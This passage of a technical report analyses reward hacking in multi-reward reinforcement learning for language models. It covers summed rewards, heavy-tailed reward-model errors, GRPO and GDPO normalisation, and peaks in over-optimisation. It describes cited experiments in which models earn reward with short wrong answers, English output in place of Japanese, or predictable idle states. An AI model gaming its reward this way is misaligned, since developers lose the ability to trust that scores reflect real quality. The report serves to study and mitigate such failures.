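A fixed sum can also fail when every term is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Their rewards were rule-based, so the effect of summing the terms can be separated from the effect of learned errors. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because format and length together gained about 0.70 points. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers,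 each worth 2 points out of 3. Once most responses looked like this, few groups contained a correct one for the training to reinforce.

The effect depended on the model. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the same rewards raised it from 8.5% to 15.9% for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why training tends to favour the easier term. In the simplest version of their model, the policy can attempt a correct answer, which succeeds with probability $\rho$, or a short one, which always succeeds, and no response achieves both. If each success earns 1 point, attempting a short answer earns 1 on average and attempting a correct one earns $\rho$. They proved that GRPO's average update leads to the short answer, even if the policy initially favours correct ones. If some responses can be both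 short and correct, the gap between the two strategies shrinks but does not reverse.

In one example, the team trained a Qwen3-1.7B model with rewards for correct answers and for using fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the model replied with only "1", using 8 tokens. The correct answer is 4, which a version trained only on correctness worked out in 205 tokens.

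Unequal weights help up to a point. If the reward is $w_P$ for a correct answer and $w_A$ for a short one, attempting a correct answer gives more reward on average only when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$, where $\rho$ is the model's success rate. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the success rate must be above 11%. Prompts vary in difficulty, so almost any weight on brevity will be too high for the hardest ones. This may be why Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

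*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, reports the same pattern in a search agent. Training on a weighted sum improved how well answers matched their sources, reduced costs and cut redundant searches, but the share of exactly correct answers fell. A learned feedback term that rewards a warm tone could also reduce correctness wherever warmth is easier to produce than a right answer, even before the model learns to exploit any error in the term.

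### Why rare, extreme errors matter

How far a flawed term can take over also depends on how often it is very wrong. In the mild case, the terms are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_i^2$. Selecting responses with a high total $s$ then changes the expected value of term $X_i$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid S = s] - \mathbb{E}[X_i] = \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[S]\big).$$

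When the weighted total rises, each term rises in proportion to its weight times its variance. If the goal, constraint and feedback scores have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 1, then with the weights from the first example, responses with a total 0.1 above average score 0.39 higher on feedback, 0.04 higher on the goal and less than 0.01 higher on the constraint. Feedback supplies 79% of the gain in the total despite having the smallest weight, while the goal improves only slowly.

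Heavy-tailed errors change this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. A response could reach a total of 20 with a quality of 10 and an error of 10, but fewer than one response in $10^{23}$ has a quality of 10 or more. An error above 20 occurs in one response out of 8,000. Almost every response with a total of about 20 therefore has an error close to 20, and its quality is on average about the same as that of a response picked at random. If the error has a weight of 0.2, it contributes more than 20 in only about one response in a million, but that is still far more common than a quality of 10.

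Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence does not rule out this problem. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Such a policy produces extreme rewards slightly more often and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

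With the $1/x^3$ tail, rewards over 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to one in 100 adds about 15 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces the far rarer rewards over 100,000 once in 10,000 responses gains the same 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. If true quality has a light tail, its average cannot change much at such a small divergence, so almost all of the gain in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, and in their theorems quality ends up roughly where it started.

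The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. They found the same contrast between heavy and light tails, under slightly stronger assumptions, when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses above a reward threshold. That result requires independence in the heavy-tailed case too.

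Two open reward models seem to have light tails. Their scores on 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot samples, mostly looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text with an extreme score found nothing more than 1.9 points above the chatbot's ordinary output, and the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write the highest-scoring text. Producing that text 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average reward, a tiny gain for a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might still find text that is easier to exploit.

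Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, so that selecting for error also selected for bad responses. Meta's heart predictor fits this view, because training exploited it even though its output is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

Kwa and colleagues give an artificial example of harmful dependence. Quality is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased. But only responses in that range can get a large error, so they dominate the highest scores, and in the limit average quality can't rise above 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned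 reward itself as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and constructs a case where training makes responses less acceptable even though the reward had looked predictive.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed for general dependence between error and quality. They found that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, and they constructed a heavy-tailed case in which over-optimisation occurs. Light tails thus remove one cause of failure, but the dependence still affects how much improvement a developer gets.

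### Trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach

Weighted sums have another limitation, which has nothing to do with measurement error. Suppose a developer has three versions of a chatbot, all scored accurately:

| Version | Helpfulness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 |
| Q | 50 | 90 |
| R | 68 | 68 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both scores. Many developers would choose R for its balance. But if helpfulness has a weight of $w$ and approval a weight of $1-w$, the totals are $50 + 40w$ for P, $90 - 40w$ for Q and 68 for R. P beats R whenever $w$ is above 0.45, and Q beats R whenever $w$ is below 0.55, so no weight gives R the highest total.

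*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point like R unsupported, because no weighted sum makes it the optimum. On a plot of the three versions, R lies just inside the straight line from P to Q, so the front bends inwards (is concave) at R. If R scored 72 on both measures, it would lie outside the line, and any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that varying the weights finds every point on a front that bulges outwards, but only the two ends of one that bends inwards throughout. A developer who adjusts the weights on such a front will see the model jump from one extreme to the other.

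*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a serious problem for language models, because the relation between a network's parameters and its scores is highly non-linear. However, a policy can choose at random, and one that behaves like P half the time and like Q the other half averages 70 on both scores, which beats R. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that once all such random policies are allowed, the set of achievable averages has no inward bends, and linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

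So in principle mixing removes the concave front, but the developer may not like the result, because each user gets either a blunt answer or a flattering one, and nobody gets the balanced answer that R would have given. The weights also don't determine the proportions of the mixture at $w = 0.5$, where P, Q and every mixture of them have the same total. And a real training run explores only some of the policies that a network could represent.

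Other ways of combining scores can select R directly. Chebyshev scalarisation, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes, minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any score from its ideal. With an ideal of 90 on both scores and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 40 points for both P and Q and 22 for R, so the method selects R.

Goodhart's law is a separate problem. Here every score was exact, so a perfect reward model would not stop one term from crowding out the others. Errors in a learned reward model can also mislead training on a front of any shape. The remedies overlap somewhat. With an ideal of 1 on each term, the Chebyshev rule picks response A in the business-plan example whatever the value of $f$, because a higher feedback score cannot make up for B's shortfall on the goal. But an inflated feedback score would still help a response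 under that rule whenever feedback had the largest shortfall.

### When extra terms help

The other terms in a sum can also limit the effect of an exploitable one. If predicted feedback were the only reward in the business-plan example, B would win as soon as its score passed A's 0.6. The goal and constraint terms raise that threshold to 1.25, so they protect against any overestimate that leaves B's score below it. OpenAI believed that its primary reward had limited sycophancy in this way until the April 2025 update weakened that reward's influence.

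Adding terms to the objective can increase the total value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, where no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimising one of the four attributes leaves a total value of 10. Optimising two gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four gives 20. Developers can also add terms that target particular exploits. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with penalties for known ways of cheating.

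The counterargument is that every new term gives the model something else to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes this point about rewards that developers add to guide training. The 8-token answer to the remainder question is an example, because a brevity reward meant to stop rambling also encouraged the model to skip the working.

An extra term restrains an exploit only if it scores the same responses as the feedback term and the exploit lowers its score. Meta's helpfulness reward did not score the same responses. A length penalty would not have stopped the goodbyes, because "bye" is short. The weighted drop in the extra term's score must also exceed the largest gain the exploit can bring, and no fixed weight can guarantee this when the feedback score has no upper limit.

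A low weight on feedback protects even less if the model can collect the reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then wait a long time without reward. If the designer also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step the agent spends at an intermediate stage, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever. Similarly, if training rewards the conversation as a whole, a chatbot that gets a little approval on every turn could have a reason to prolong the conversation instead of solving the user's problem.

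A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may well share the first one's bias towards confident or flattering answers, and adding it to the sum would then increase the reward for exploiting that bias. A check with different weaknesses, such as running the code or comparing an answer with a reference, is more likely to give a low score when the feedback score is too high. Such checks are scarce for advice, companionship and other open-ended conversation, where developers rely most on learned feedback.

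## Checking how much each term steers training

A term's influence on training depends on how much its score varies between responses to the same prompt, as well as on its weight. Predicted feedback with a weight of 0.2 can therefore account for nearly all of what the model learns, rather than the fifth a developer might expect.

### Correlation with the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measured a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage, the number that determines whether GRPO makes a response more or less likely. Write $X_i$ for term $i$ after multiplication by its weight, and $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation among the responses to a prompt. $T$ is the total of all the terms and $\sigma_T$ is its standard deviation, so the advantage is $A = (T - \mathrm{mean}(T))/\sigma_T$. Subtracting the mean has no effect on a covariance, and dividing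 by $\sigma_T$ divides the covariance by the same amount. The covariance of $X_i$ with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)}{\sigma_T}.$$

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_T}.$$

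If the terms are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma_T$. Take the weights from the business-plan example, and suppose the feedback score varies ten times as much as the other two:

| | Goal | Constraint | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation after weighting | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

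The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.208$, and feedback supplies 92% of its variance. A response that is one standard deviation better than average on the goal and the constraint, and one standard deviation worse on feedback, gets an advantage of 0.24 + 0.14 − 0.96 = −0.58, so training makes it less likely. For the three terms to influence training in the ratio of their current weights, 5:3:2, the developer would have to cut the feedback weight to 0.02.

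Correlation between the terms can reverse a term's influence. Suppose people tend to dislike correct answers to some kind of question, so that the goal and feedback scores have a correlation of −0.5. With the same weights and spreads, the goal term's correlation with the advantage is −0.27. On average, training then makes more correct answers less likely, even though correctness has the largest weight.

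The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose is per-term normalisation, which divides each term by its own standard deviation before adding the terms up. With weights, the advantage of response $y$ becomes

$$A(y) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_i(y) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)},$$

where $R_i$ is the unweighted score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to one prompt. If $K$ terms are uncorrelated and have equal weights, each one's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.58 for three terms. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlations are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32, whatever the original spreads were.

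### Translations that stopped being translations

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method by training three small models to translate English into Japanese with two equally weighted rewards. The rewards were BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. For Llama-3.2-3B, the standard deviation of the jReadability scores was roughly 2 to 3.5 times that of the BLEURT scores, depending on the kind of text. If the ratio were 3 and the rewards were uncorrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.95 with jReadability and 0.32 with BLEURT.

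The win rates below come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without division by $\sigma_T$ | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Per-term normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

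The GRPO model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and sometimes answered in simple English. One English paraphrase got a readability score of 0.99, while the other model's Japanese translation of the same passage got 0.40. Leaving out the division by $\sigma_T$ reduced the damage, although in theory it doesn't change the correlations, because the division rescales all the advantages for a prompt by the same factor. So the outcome depends on the size of the updates as well as the correlation.

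The damage also depended on the model. GRPO lowered BLEURT slightly for the other two small models, Sarashina and Qwen, yet GPT-4o-mini chose their new translations over the old ones in 66% and 53% of comparisons, respectively. Per-term normalisation raised those figures to 77% and 89%. In a further test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved readability without reducing accuracy.

Answering in English involved both crowding out and an error in the readability score, which misjudged English text. Training exploited that error. The same thing happened with translation into Chinese, where the share of Llama's outputs in some other language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% with per-term normalisation. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the reward for text that a language detector didn't recognise as Chinese. With this penalty, GRPO's share of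 such outputs dropped to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33% to 71.5%, close to the 74% that per-term normalisation achieved with the same penalty. Once a developer knows about an exploit, repairing the score can therefore work about as well as rebalancing the terms.

### Why an easy reward wins at most weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same per-term normalisation in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA, for a different reason. They noticed that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Suppose the model writes two responses and there are two yes/no rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. They are the same if the other response earns both rewards, so the model learns no more from a response that earns both than from one that earns only one. GDPO's advantages when the other response earns both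 are −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

GRPO can also fail to distinguish between kinds of success. If only the first of four responses is correct, and only the second and third are short enough, equal weights give totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the correct answer the same advantage, 0.58, as the two short wrong ones. Per-term normalisation gives the correct answer 0.73 and the short wrong ones 0.42, because it gives more credit for the rarer success.

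GDPO doesn't remove every tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. At equal weights, the two normalised terms cancel exactly and every response gets an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. So if a model's answers are always either correct or short but never both, equally weighted GDPO doesn't train it to prefer one kind over the other.

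GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a tool-calling task, where a model has to request the right function in the right format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO, averaged over five runs. The differences were larger in mathematics, where Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

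The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached almost the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but it recovered less under GRPO and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

A developer who cared more about correctness would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditional length reward, which gives the extra point only if the answer is both correct and short. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the length limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

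| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of responses were too long, and no setting restored the starting accuracy. With the conditional reward, GDPO beat the starting accuracy at every weight, and GRPO did so at every weight below 1. More responses exceeded the limit than with the ordinary reward, though still far fewer than before training. Each reduction in the weight also made the model less strict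 about length, as intended.

One reason for the weight's small effect is specific to GRPO. When every response to a prompt is wrong, the responses differ only in length, and the weight $w$ cancels from the advantage:

$$A = \frac{wL - \mathrm{mean}(wL)}{\mathrm{std}(wL)} = \frac{L - \mathrm{mean}(L)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}.$$

GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so this can't explain its results. The difference in difficulty can probably explain them, since the brevity reward is still easier to get even at a lower weight.

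In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the cancellation by training Qwen3 agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward, multiplied by 0.1, for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. In groups where all four attempts had failed, this extra reward largely determined the advantages. The agents drifted towards familiar, predictable situations, until their predictions were perfect and they completed almost no tasks. Cutting the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages, and the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter agent ended at 0% or 1% each time. When Wang stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% that the agent reached with no prediction reward.

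Removing that division isn't always safe. When Liu and colleagues removed it in the tool-calling task, the model got the required format right 0% of the time. Correctness there ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. The division amplifies a small term whenever the larger ones are tied. Keeping it probably helped the model learn the required format in Liu's task, but in Wang's experiment it amplified a reward that the agents could exploit.

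### When balancing the terms strengthens a bad one

Most of the rewards in these experiments are formulas or automatic checks, such as length limits, format rules and comparisons with a known answer. The results are therefore good evidence about crowding out, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model exploits errors in a reward learned from human approval.

Ichihara and colleagues ran one test with a learned model of preferences. They combined RM-Mistral-7B, which tends to prefer long answers, with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's RM-Mistral score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Per-term normalisation left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right result for two conflicting rewards. But they reported no independent judgement of the answers in this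 test, so it is unclear whether GRPO's higher score reflected better answers or merely longer ones, and whether per-term normalisation kept Llama from exploiting RM-Mistral-7B or from learning.

Balancing would help in the first worked example, where it cuts the feedback term's correlation with the advantage from 0.96 to 0.32. But it increases the term's influence if the feedback scores barely differ. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, the feedback term's correlation with the advantage is only 0.03 in a plain weighted sum, and per-term normalisation raises it to 0.32. If the reward model can't reliably distinguish the responses and the small differences are mostly error, normalisation makes that error about ten times as influential. This might happen with Meta's heart predictor, whose scores averaged between 0.02 and 0.03, if a developer normalised them alongside a 0-or-1 reward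 for correctness.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) expresses this concern mathematically. When GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the minimum noise in its estimate of the best update is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Halving their standard deviation therefore quadruples the minimum, if nothing else changes. Wang's experiments included a reward of random numbers that the agent could not influence, with the same variance as the prediction reward. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the usual rate, so an amplified term can do harm even when the agent has nothing to exploit.

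Noise can also inflate a term's spread, and in that case balancing helps. Ichihara and colleagues built an artificial task with 50 options and three measurements of each option's value, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest measurement, while per-term normalisation found better options sooner because it gave the precise ones more influence. Equal influence was an improvement, but a developer who knew which measurement was most precise would have relied on it much more heavily. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability.

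In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measure influence most directly, using a reward that is easy to exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without giving it the right answers. They used two equally weighted rewards, one for how many of the model's other attempts at a problem reached the same answer, and one for how confident the model was in its own words. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much as the agreement reward to the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update. Per-term normalisation made the two contributions similar. After 280 steps, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 67.2% with per-term normalisation and 46.5% without it.

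Both of those runs also had an extra penalty on the words most responsible for making the model overconfident. Without the penalty, the balanced version still collapsed, from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. A model trained on confidence alone had reached 0% by step 200. Balancing a flawed reward against a better one therefore delayed the model's exploitation of the flaws but did not prevent it.

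Other tests from 2026 found smaller benefits than the original papers did, or none. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. Across four benchmarks, GDPO's average score was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest, 7 billion parameters. Their own method did best at every size. It keeps the plain weighted sum and replaces only the standard deviation that GRPO divides it by, so the balance of terms within a group stays the same. Unlike the standard deviation, the new divisor doesn't shrink when only a minor reward varies, so that reward's influence stays small. This suggests that giving the rewards equal influence was not the most important improvement for those coding models.

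*What Broke & Why* describes four attempts to use versions of GDPO, none of which beat a plain sum that gave the secondary rewards only for correct answers. Two had technical problems, including a run that ran out of memory, so they provide little evidence about the method. The paper attributes the other two failures to the extra terms diluting the signal from correctness. That fits the formula: with five uncorrelated terms of equal influence, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance in the advantage. Per-term normalisation treats the terms equally, so it can't reflect that one matters more. In Li and colleagues' model of a hard and an easy reward, it also leads the policy to choose the easy one, and in their experiments it substantially reduced correctness.

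Per-term normalisation works particularly badly when the model has almost mastered one of the rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are within the length limit and two are correct, one of which is the response that is too long. With equal weights, that response gets +2.65 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −1.23 before any final rescaling. A short wrong answer gets −0.12. GRPO would have given them both −0.26. The correct answer is penalised so heavily because normalisation magnifies rare outcomes, including failures, and few responses are now too long.

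*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced a reward's weight as the reward's average approached its maximum. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, although each comparison used only one training run per method. The result indicates that how much influence a term should have changes during training.

### Measuring influence during a run

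A developer can check effective influence from scores that the training program computes anyway. The calculation takes five steps.

1. **Log each term separately.** For every response, record the unweighted score on each term, the prompt it belongs to and the advantage that the update actually used. The total alone can't show which term produced it.

2. **Compute each term's weighted spread and its correlation with the advantage.** Multiply each score by its weight, subtract the average for that prompt, and pool the results over several hundred prompts. Pooling matters because a handful of responses gives a poor estimate of spread. *DVAO* (2026) warns that estimates may become noisy in groups of four or fewer. The two numbers belong together, since a term with a tiny spread can still have a high correlation with the advantage if it tends to agree with a dominant term. With per-term normalisation,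 use the normalised scores.

3. **Count the prompts on which only one term varies.** On those prompts, under GRPO, that term has a correlation of 1 with the advantage at any positive weight. If the feedback term is often the only one that varies, lowering its weight will achieve little.

4. **Compare the results with the intended priorities.** If a term has too much influence only because of its scale, dividing it by a standard deviation measured before training may be enough. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed scaling of this kind and found no reward hacking, with results only slightly worse than those of per-term normalisation. It also avoids magnifying a term on prompts where its scores happen to be almost equal, provided that the program doesn't then divide by the group's spread as well. But a single scale may not suit every kind of prompt. Llama's average readability score was 0.43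 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, so it is worth computing the figures for each kind separately. If the problem is that one term is much easier to satisfy, rescaling won't solve it, and paying for that term only when the goal is met is more promising.

5. **Repeat the measurement as training proceeds.** Suppose correctness scores 0 or 1 with a weight of 0.5, feedback has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. When half the answers to each prompt are correct, correctness has a correlation of 0.93 with the advantage and feedback 0.37. Once 99% are correct, the figures are 0.45 and 0.90. Feedback has taken over although nobody changed a weight, and any errors in it now matter much more than they did at the start.

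The correlation is less useful when each term scores its own set of prompts, as in Meta's chatbot, because each term's correlation on its own prompts is then always 1. The developer can instead measure how much each set of prompts contributes to the gradient, much as Joarder and colleagues did for their two rewards.

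## Estimating how far a learned reward can be pushed

A developer needs to know both how strongly the feedback term steers training and how far training can raise it before the responses get worse. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one learned reward and no other terms, where true quality typically rises to a peak and then falls.

Gao and colleagues traced such curves with the same gold-model set-up they used to test the KL penalty. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

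### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score. The results fitted one formula for best-of-$N$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own values of both. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. However, the best-of-$N$ formula, which they chose using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ (a KL of about 6), correctly predicted the scores up to $N = 60{,}000$ (a KL of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite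 as $d$ approaches zero.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$N$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d = 5$, where the KL is 25 and the gain is 2.5. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 10$. Best-of-$N$ has a KL of about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so reaching this peak would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, far more than anyone has tested. If $b = 0.2$ instead, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, which would take about 1,400 responses per prompt.

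For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$\log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak is at $d = 10.3$, a KL of 106, and the gain is 3.1. Using the best-of-$N$ value of $b = 0.1$ here would put the peak at a KL of 66 million, so coefficients from one method can't be used for the other. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to locate. If $b$ is 10% higher than the developer thinks, the peak moves from a KL of 106 to 58. The same error in the best-of-$N$ illustration moves that peak only from 25 to 21.

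A developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ by having people, or a stronger model, score responses at several distances. Each gain divided by $d$ should fall on a straight line when plotted against $d$ for best-of-$N$, or against $\log d$ for reinforcement learning. Suppose best-of-$N$ gains 0.9 at $d = 1$ and 1.6 at $d = 2$. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.8, so $b = 0.1$, $a = 1$ and the predicted peak is at $d = 5$. If the second gain were 1.5, the predicted peak would be at $d = 3.5$, at about half the KL. Measurements taken well before the peak therefore give an unreliable estimate of where it is.

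The curve is flat near its peak. In the best-of-$N$ illustration, stopping at $d = 4$ gives 96% of the maximum gain with 64% of the KL needed to reach the peak, and stopping at half the peak distance gives 75% of the maximum gain. If the estimated peak is uncertain, it makes sense to stop well short of it.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy, so the improvement came from a smaller $b$.

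More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one didn't change the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in these experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

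Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$N$, both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimise. A KL limit measured with best-of-$N$, which takes little compute, therefore can't be applied to a reinforcement learning run. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

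The KL penalty acted like early stopping, but it also widened the gap between what the reward model predicted and what the policy achieved. At a given distance from the initial policy, runs with the penalty got higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores.

Gao and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound on over-optimisation, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Such an experiment therefore can't detect a problem like Meta's, where the labels themselves rewarded the wrong thing.

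### Why the true reward turns down

The formulas describe the fall in quality but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for environments with a finite number of states and actions. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Each reward increases fastest in one direction across this solid, and the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's by some angle.

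In the interior of the solid, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face, where it has stopped taking some action altogether and can't go further in that direction. Training then continues along the face, and the proxy reward rises more slowly. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward falls. By analogy, a chatbot might first win approval by being less rude, which is a real improvement. Once it is no longer rude, flattery may be the only way left to win more approval.

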